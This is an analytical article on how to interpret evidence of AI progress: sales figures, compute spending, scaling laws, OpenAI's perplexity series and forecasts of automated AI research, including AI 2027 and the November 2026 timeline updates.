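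Repeat purchases are stronger evidence than first ones, because the buyer has had time to find out whether the product works. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, which means existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that customers may cut their spending or switch to cheaper or open models.

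Most other figures in the news are less reliable. A run rate, or annualised revenue, is sales over a short period scaled up to a full year. Auditors don't check it, and each company calculates it in its own way.

| Figure | Who states it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 revenue: $4.6 billion | Anthropic, in its prospectus | Audited annual accounts |
| Anthropic, run rate in July 2026: over $65 billion | Unnamed sources, to Reuters | Unaudited |
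| OpenAI, third-quarter 2026 revenue: $10 billion | An unnamed source, to Bloomberg | Unaudited |
| OpenAI, run rate in September 2026: nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources, to Axios | Unaudited, later revised |
| OpenAI, run rate in September 2026: almost $50 billion | OpenAI, to investors, according to press reports | Unaudited |

The two September revenue run rate figures for OpenAI differ by $20 billion. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported the higher one on 29 September. Ten days later, The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) cited a source who attributed the gap mainly to an attempt to make the figure comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud companies. According to Business Today, however, investors had added 70% growth to an earlier figure of $40 billion.

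Quarterly revenue provides a check on annualized figures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* implies an average rate of $40 billion a year for July to September. If sales grew steadily by 50% a quarter, the annual rate at the end of September would have been about $49 billion. Only the lower figure fits OpenAI's own way of counting.

### What else moves sales, users and prices

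*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's expectations. According to the report, GPT-6.2 was at least partly to blame. But that model came out on 17 November, so it can't have affected October's revenue, and it had less than two weeks to affect the November figure.

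When prices fall, use can also grow without revenue growing. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra costs less than a third as much as GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam. A customer who pays by the token and sees the same saving could do three times as much work without adding to OpenAI's revenue. Revenue growth can also slow while capability keeps rising. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from more than 140% to about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, while its models were improving faster than before, by METR's estimate.

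Subsidies have the opposite effect, because they attract customers who might not pay the full price. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that Mowshowitz quotes, calculated that a $200 monthly Claude subscription covers up to $11,726 of Claude Opus 5.5 use at list prices. The actual subsidy is smaller, because few subscribers use their whole allowance and list prices include a profit margin. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion. Much of that may be spending on future models, but the loss doesn't show how many customers would stay if prices covered all the company's costs. Some firms may also be paying for AI that isn't useful to them yet because they expect later models to be better.

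User numbers depend heavily on distribution. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) claims 1.2 billion weekly users, but only about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. A free product with a famous name can gain users without improving, and its owner can sell advertising to them. OpenAI's advertising revenue had reached an annualised $3 billion by late November, according to a company statement in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

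Falling prices are evidence about efficiency. Roodman and Emberson, whose study appears in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026, found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter for three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. This shows how quickly an existing ability becomes affordable, but it is weak evidence of how fast the best models are improving. The estimate is also only as reliable as the tests that define "a fixed level". A cheap model trained heavily for those tests will appear to match an expensive one that is better at everything else.

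### How to read a launch announcement

1. Note who can use the model, from what date, and which abilities the company has restricted. Treat the date as the latest by which the company had the abilities it is selling.
2. Find out who ran each test, and whether the tested version is the one on sale.
3. Check that the rival's score comes from the same tasks, harness, effort setting and number of attempts. The footnotes often contain the differences.
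4. Compare the table with the one from the company's previous launch. If a benchmark has disappeared, look for the new model's score elsewhere.
5. Look for missing rivals, including any model released in the past few weeks.
6. Compare the cost of a completed task at the effort setting you would use, since the price per token leaves out how many tokens the model needs.
7. For any sales figure, find out who states it, what period it covers and whether an auditor has checked it.
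8. Wait for independent test results before changing your estimate of how fast AI is improving.

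## Reading compute and spending

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, more than half its revenue for the period. People often cite sums like this as a sign of how capable AI is becoming. But "compute" can mean the money companies invest in data centres, the capacity of their installed chips, the computation used to train one model, or the computation used to run finished models for users. These four grow at different rates, and outsiders know some of them much better than others.

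### Four quantities behind the word "compute"

Capital spending is the easiest figure to find because listed companies publish it. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* puts planned 2026 spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta, or about $745 billion in total. Adding the AI companies' own computing bills would count many machines twice, since Anthropic rents chips that Amazon and Google have bought.

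A dollar also buys different amounts of computing at different times. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. But the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a company could pay that much more for the same capacity.

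Installed capacity has to be estimated because chip makers often don't disclose exact sales. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, Epoch AI works from financial reports and analysts' figures. Epoch AI converts each chip into an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia model. By the end of 2025, companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents, of which 12 million were running if installation takes two quarters, or 16 million if it takes one.

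Bogaart and colleagues reported in November 2026 that new capacity, measured by the chips sold each quarter, was growing 2.5-fold a year, or doubling every nine months. Total capacity roughly tripled in 2025. The two rates can differ for years after a surge like that of 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed again recently, but Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

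Even an exact count of chips would not give a single figure for capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first figure assumes that each agent works from a history of 262,000 tokens, so it depends on the size and speed of a chip's memory as well as its arithmetic, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The agent figure is theoretical, and when Epoch AI checked it with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chips achieved about half the predicted throughput.

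Analysts estimate the computation used to train a model by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice and the length of the training run. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of that speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. If analysts know a model's size, they can instead multiply its number of parameters by the number of tokens it was trained on and by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter per token.

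Epoch AI estimates, again according to Heffernan, that training computation for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An analysis of models since 2018 attributes the growth to larger clusters of chips (1.7-fold a year), longer runs (1.5-fold) and faster chips (1.4-fold). These multiply to only about 3.6, which leaves part of the fivefold growth unexplained. Developers of closed models have mostly stopped disclosing these inputs. Epoch AI says it has limited data on such models after early 2025, and there are no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, so applying the fivefold rate to them is extrapolation.

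The split between training models and running them is also mostly secret, but Anthropic's prospectus gives some limits. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. That second share includes failed experiments and Anthropic staff's own use of Claude, so the final training run of any one model may be a small part of it. For the whole industry, Heffernan gives nearly the reverse split, with about two-thirds of computation in 2026 going to running models. The industry's total is therefore a poor basis for guessing how much one developer spends on training.

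### From computation to prediction

Language models get better at predicting text in a remarkably regular way as developers train them with more computation. Researchers describe the pattern with a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−b)

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then averaging the results. C is the training computation. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because no model can predict every word a person will write. Researchers estimate E, A and b from a series of smaller training runs, then use the formula to predict the loss of a large run before they pay for it.

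In the following invented example, E is 0.5, A is 0.5 and b is 0.1:

| Training computation | Removable loss, A · C^(−b) | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Each tenfold increase in computation cuts the removable loss by about a fifth, so halving that loss takes about a thousand times as much computation. If computation grows fivefold a year, that increase would take a little over four years.

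The relationship between loss and useful ability is much less regular. Suppose a task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 0.5% of attempts. At 97% per step it succeeds in 22% of attempts, and at 99% in 61%. A small, steady improvement in prediction could therefore produce almost no visible progress for a while and then a sudden jump. Other tasks may depend on a few rare tokens that hardly affect the average loss, or on skills that the model acquires only in later training.

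Satariano, Mozur and colleagues write in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that confidence in scaling laws drives the spending. But these laws predict only a model's loss, not the abilities investors are paying for.

### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its own base models, which have finished pretraining (learning to predict text) but not the later stages of training. Until then, developers had treated such figures as trade secrets. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss as log-perplexity, where perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the correct next token a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

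The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that OpenAI keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The last two columns of this table follow from the published values, assuming natural logarithms:

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
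| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| The model that began to solve open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

The numbers move very little compared with the change in what the models can do. Pachocki argues that each small gain has come with new abilities: fluent conversation at 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, and major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. He adds that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

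Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure partly because it can still distinguish the newest models, whereas the tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4. He also expects AI to contribute increasingly to pretraining research, possibly with a surge of advances as soon as 2027, and perplexity would reflect those gains whether people or machines produced them. He wants developers to agree on a level of perplexity that they will not pass until they can monitor their models better. He did not propose a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

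#### The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

The series is a poor record of progress between 2023 and 2025. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet GPT-5, released between the two, scored far higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the gain must have come from later training and from letting models reason before they answer. Pachocki acknowledges that this reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its perplexity.

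From GPT-5.3 onwards, the loss fell steeply. OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to designing the company's most recent models. The fall is good evidence that pretraining is improving again, but weaker evidence that lower loss caused the breakthroughs in mathematics, because the models also improved in many other ways over the same months.

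Part of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Longer tokens hold more information, so each one is harder to predict. If tokens became 10% longer, an equally good model's loss would rise from 0.90 to 0.99. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the change. If it didn't, the flat stretch may hide some progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that there was little test text.

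Tokenizers also complicate comparisons between companies. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819, with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored close to that, because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had access to OpenAI's test text. For other developers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests measuring loss per byte instead of per token, which removes the effect of token length. Those developers would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

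Nobody knows the floor, E, either, and its value greatly affects how the series looks. If E is 0.5 for this text, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 47% of the removable loss. If E is 0.7, it removed 79%, and the models are already close to the floor. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a flattening curve would not show that progress had slowed.

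### Effective compute

Developers can lower the loss with better methods as well as with more computation. Algorithmic efficiency measures the improvement in methods. If last year's methods needed 3 × 10^26 operations to reach a certain loss and this year's need 10^26, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency, which gives the amount of computation the old methods would have needed for the same result.

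With fivefold yearly growth in training computation, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed gain in efficiency:

| | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute after one year | 15-fold | 30-fold |
| After two years | 225-fold | 900-fold |
| Fall in removable loss after two years, with b = 0.1 | 42% | 49% |

Two estimates that differ by a factor of two after one year will differ by a factor of four after two years. The last row shows that this gap has a much smaller effect on loss, because under the scaling law loss falls slowly as compute grows. The gap may have a large effect on ability if an important skill appears between the two levels of compute.

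Both rates are plausible. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year. Methods may have improved faster since then, but the companies with the best evidence don't publish it.

To measure the efficiency gain from better algorithms directly, a developer would have to train a large model with outdated methods, which is expensive and has no commercial use. Researchers therefore test old and new methods on small models, but some improvements save far more computation on large ones. They also have to decide whether better training data counts as a better algorithm. Loss doesn't measure the effect of reasoning, so an efficiency gain calculated from loss would leave out most of what changed between GPT-4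 and GPT-5.2.

Falling prices for running AI models don't show how much the cost of training them has fallen. Roodman and Emberson found that the cost of running a model fell 13-fold a year. After allowing for chips that provide 49% more computing per dollar each year, the yearly fall is still nearly ninefold. Some of that comes from developers training small models to imitate large ones, and some may come from lower profit margins.

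### Why spending is a poor measure of capability

Capability does not always follow training computation closely. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable because OpenAI put more of its effort into the later stages of training. More recently, METR concluded with confidence that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

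Comparisons between companies are no more reliable. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, while press reports put OpenAI's cloud computing bill at $16 billion. Yet an Anthropic model held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, though the rapid growth of Anthropic's computing since 2025 may explain part of its success. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than the 1.7 million OpenAI was renting, but Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on its platforms. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* argued in May 2026 that only five companies had been able to spend billions on developing frontier models, and that three of them had had little success.

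Spending reflects what investors and managers expected when they signed the contracts. Anthropic links its revenue per dollar of computing to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Much of the money in the headlines has not been spent. Business Standard puts Anthropic's future computing obligations at $518 billion, while Tom's Hardware counts $782 billion to $807 billion in deals by including maximum amounts and estimates. One of those deals, for up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, allows either side to withdraw at 90 days' notice from early 2027.

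Expectations can also change for reasons unrelated to AI models. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, growth in spending depends on cash reserves and borrowing. Spending could therefore fall because interest rates rose, or grow because credit was cheap, whether or not models were improving.

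### What spending limits

Spending is harder for companies to fake than benchmark scores. A developer can train a model for a particular test or publish only its best results, but it can't carry out a training run without the chips and electricity. Auditors check the accounts, and data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI can therefore track the largest AI data centres by name, and finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

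Readers can use these figures to estimate the most computation a company could perform. With 1.7 million H100 equivalents running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, OpenAI could have performed at most about 5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at the end of 2025, and only by stopping all its other work. The same arithmetic can help identify impossible claims. A start-up with 1,000 H100s, for example, would need about 25 years to repeat the 90-day run on 100,000 chips described earlier. It might still build a comparable model with less computation by using more efficient methods or training on a larger model's answers.

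World chip production also limits how fast a company's computing power can grow, though it has not yet held back the leading companies. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. It could grow faster than the world total because, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with a 20% share and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's triples. Within five years they would use about 80% of the total, and soon afterwards their computing power could grow no faster than the world's supply of chips.

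## Extending a measured trend into a forecast

A forecast needs a growth rate and a target level at which AI could do something important, such as take over AI research. Until a few years ago, forecasters had no long series of capability scores to extend, so they relied on comparisons with the brain or on expert opinion.

### Brains and expert opinion

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known comparison with the brain. Cotra estimates how much computation a developer would need to train a model that could transform the economy, and when someone could afford it. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in the billion seconds (32 years) a person takes to become a skilled adult, which is the report's lowest anchor. The highest anchor, about 10^41, is a rough estimate of all the computation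 our ancestors' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution.

Cotra's median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. The anchors allow almost any date. A 90-day run on 100,000 H100 chips performs about 300 times as much computation as the lowest anchor, but at fivefold growth a year, training runs would need another 21 years to reach the highest. Benchmark results couldn't narrow this range much, because the method doesn't use them.

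Surveys have a different weakness in that their answers depend on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median time until AI had an even chance of outperforming people was 23 years when the question was about tasks and 92 years when it was about occupations. Forecasters with good records on political questions, known as "superforecasters", were no more certain. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament with 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 33 superforecasters surveyed in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, gave a median 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2048.

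### The AI Futures Project's method

The AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, builds its forecasts on measured progress. Its first major work was *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028, according to a co-author's summary in Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*.

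The group's later forecasts come from a mathematical model. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version of the model dated this milestone roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how METR's time horizon has grown with effective compute.
2. Choose the time horizon that would amount to an Automated Coder.
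3. Work out how much effective compute a model with that horizon would need.
4. Project when a developer will reach that amount, allowing for AI's own help with research along the way.

The second step is the weakest. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite one does. People also disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and the answer can change the forecast date greatly.

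In August 2026 the group therefore added two other ways to set the target. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters subtract 1 and estimate how fast the remainder doubles. Suppose uplift is 1.5 today and the remainder, 0.5, doubles every six months. Uplift then reaches 9 after two years and 33 after three. Someone who thinks full automation requires an uplift of 33 would forecast it only a year later than someone who thinks it requires 9, even though their requirements differ almost fourfold. The drawback is that uplift figures usually come from engineers' own estimates.

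The other addition is revenue. Customers' payments are harder to inflate than a test score, but they also depend on prices and subsidies.

### How far small differences carry

METR considered 16 hours the longest horizon its original tasks could measure reliably. From that starting point, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives five doublings in 18 months and a horizon of 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. A doubling time of seven months, close to METR's long-run figure, gives about 95 hours over the same period, or a little over two weeks of full-time work. METR's data support both rates, depending on the year from which the trend is measured.

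The choice of target matters even more. This table shows how long a 16-hour horizon would take to reach three possible targets:

| Horizon that would amount to automating research | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 12 months | 24 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 25 months | 49 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 37 months | 72 months |

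Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours would bring these dates forward by five months at the faster rate and nine at the slower one. Most of the disagreement would remain, because better measurements of today's models can't establish which rate to use.

The forecast also depends on the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on programming tasks that are easy to check are about 20 times those on METR's suite. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 15 months at the faster rate. The same post predicted horizons of years to decades on such tasks by the end of 2026, but only hours or days at 90% reliability. The automation of AI research would be close if that research consisted of easily checked programming, but the longer horizon is almost irrelevant if research depends on choosing which experiments are worth running.

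### The November 2026 update

The project's dates have moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before full automation. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* that many people had moved their forecasts later as they saw how uneven AI's performance was. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new version of the time horizon.

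The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

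They estimate from METR's findings that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and they extend the trend in several ways:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in models' "research taste" (judgment about what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
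| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research its models lead | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks because the methods draw heavily on data from one company over about a year. An error in those data would shift several of the dates together.

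The speed-up in the last row is hard to interpret because it was so unexpected. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Such a surprise can mean that AI is moving unexpectedly fast, that the model is wrong or that the measurement is wrong. If someone trusts the 4% and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that METR would have arrived at such a figure even if the true speed-up were smaller, the probability that the speed-up is real is only about 17%. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model had been wrong. They reached no firm conclusion about why, and they describe that analysis as highly preliminary.

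They also say their result holds only if METR is right ("if they're right"), and warn that staff may be too optimistic when they report their own speed-up. Outsiders can't settle the matter while METR's key evidence stays redacted. Cotra, who takes the danger very seriously, told readers that the debate needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence" (quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

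### How past forecasts have done

For several years, most forecasters have underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median forecast for the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, was 14%, while models reached 33%. An earlier study by the institute found that forecasters had also underestimated AI on three other benchmarks.

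Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts, including his own. He had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected, but the actual score had reached 94% by September. Progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem was about 2054. The panel was closer. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report a median 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, with OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, although formal validation could take several years. That result would fit a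 long run of underestimates, although a single early success wouldn't refute a 60% forecast.

Forecasts have been more accurate over short periods. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on two more. On the fifth, a cybersecurity test, the median was 20 points too low, apparently in part because respondents hadn't extended the existing trend. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now.

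The panel's current forecasts may repeat the error. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in June 2026 the median expert expected a model to first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2030, while superforecasters expected this in 2028. According to Todd, the 80% horizon had already reached three hours in April. It would reach eight hours in about September 2026 if it doubled every 3.6 months from there, or in February 2027 if it doubled every seven. The experts' date is therefore plausible only if growth slows severely or METR's 80% horizons are unreliable, and there is some evidence that the horizons are unreliable.

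#### Grading *AI 2027*

The people who wrote the scenario graded it early on and found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Second Thoughts objected that this average consisted mainly of benchmark scores and data centre construction, and that AI's speed-up of research, which drives the whole scenario, was at only 17% of its predicted value. One of the scenario's writers replied that revenue, which reflects real use, had since overtaken the prediction. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

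By August the group estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. If everything continued at that pace, AI would pass the human level between October 2027 and June 2028 instead of in mid-2027. This is a good result for a scenario that many people dismissed, especially since it described the course its authors thought most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast. But the original gap in research speed-up matters more than the average, because the scenario's final year doesn't happen without that speed-up. METR's estimate would close the gap and put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. So the grade on the most important item depends on the same partly redacted report as the new forecast.

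#### Later dates while scores rise

In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, was that the first general AI system would arrive in 2031. By July 2026, the site listed October 2032. Meanwhile, the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 142 to 154 in the first year of that period.

Forecasters can reasonably move their dates either earlier or later. In 2024 they already expected scores to rise, so a rise should move their dates earlier only if it is faster than they expected. The date also depends on the requirement that takes longest to meet. Metaculus's definition of general AI includes a robotics task, and 80,000 Hours points out that robotics lags behind other fields, so rapid progress in mathematics may barely change the date.

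The median forecast also moves later as time passes without AGI. Suppose forecasters in 2024 gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by July 2026 and a 50% chance by 2031. Once July 2026 has passed without it, the chance of arrival by 2031 falls to 43% (38 divided by 88), and the median moves later even though nobody has learned anything surprising. The group of forecasters may also include different people than before. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* follows named individuals for this reason, and finds that Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

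### How much weight to give the trend

Todd's explanation of his own errors is a good argument for extending trends. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and people who had reasons to expect a slowdown, some of them very confident, did worse than people who extended the line. When Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted AI's success in mathematics in July 2025, Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

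That record mostly covers quantities people were already measuring, such as benchmark scores and revenue. It gives much less support to forecasts of automated research, which require a target as well as a trend. If Naam is right that internal results at OpenAI lag far behind METR's chart, extending the chart more accurately won't improve those forecasts.

#### Limits on data, money and feedback

The philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. One reason to agree is that some recent gains came from scaling up reinforcement learning, which will be much harder to repeat. Suppose it takes 1% of a model's training computation. Increasing it 99-fold would make it equal to the rest and only double the total. Another 99-fold increase would multiply the total by about 50. Money is a related limit, since companies can increase spending beyond their own cash only while lenders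 are willing. Marcus has long argued that unreliability is a basic flaw of these systems, which greater scale won't necessarily fix.

Feedback may be the most serious limit, because developers can't automatically reward a model for work that needs judgment. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report concerns only the automation of AI research. An AI that was superhuman at that research might still need data from medicine, law or factories before it could outperform experts in those areas, and collecting that data takes time.

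The usual reply is that people have predicted such limits before and the trend has continued. The November 2026 scores show no slowdown. According to METR's summary, as Mowshowitz quotes it, METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing and data at Anthropic and saw no evidence of any that would stop progress within 12 months. METR isn't confident in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Also, a limit that starts to matter in 2028 wouldn't show up in today's scores.

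#### Theory and inside access

A trend line can't show what will happen if the process behind it changes, as it would if AI took over AI research. Only a theory of that process can address this, for instance by estimating how quickly good ideas run out. But theories of AI progress have produced enormous ranges of forecasts, as with the biological anchors, or have missed badly, as when the AI Futures model assigned a probability of under 4% to the result METR then reported.

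Theory is more useful for testing explanations. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to examine what else could have sped up Anthropic's progress. If the company had twice as much computing for experiments as its usual trend predicts, that alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast. METR's finding leaves this possible, since it ruled out only faster growth in training computation. Tadepalli also finds the staff's reported speed-up implausible. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, the company should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers before giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40%, which implies they work about 1.3 times as fast with AI.

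The baseline for that comparison was GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, rather than work without AI, so the full speed-up is larger. Tadepalli's figures also account for less than METR measured. Making researchers 1.3 times as fast makes overall progress about 1.1 times as fast, and combining this with 1.24 gives about 1.4, at the bottom of METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Some of the gap may be measurement error, and Tadepalli accepts that AI's true contribution was probably somewhat higher.

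People who trust those with inside access can reply that outsiders were the last to notice the acceleration, because much of it showed up in unreleased models. Company leaders have also forecast better than most. Todd finds that events they predicted within six months have typically taken six to 18 months. Anthropic's own forecast can soon be checked. In March 2025 it told the US government to expect AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treated this forecast sceptically.

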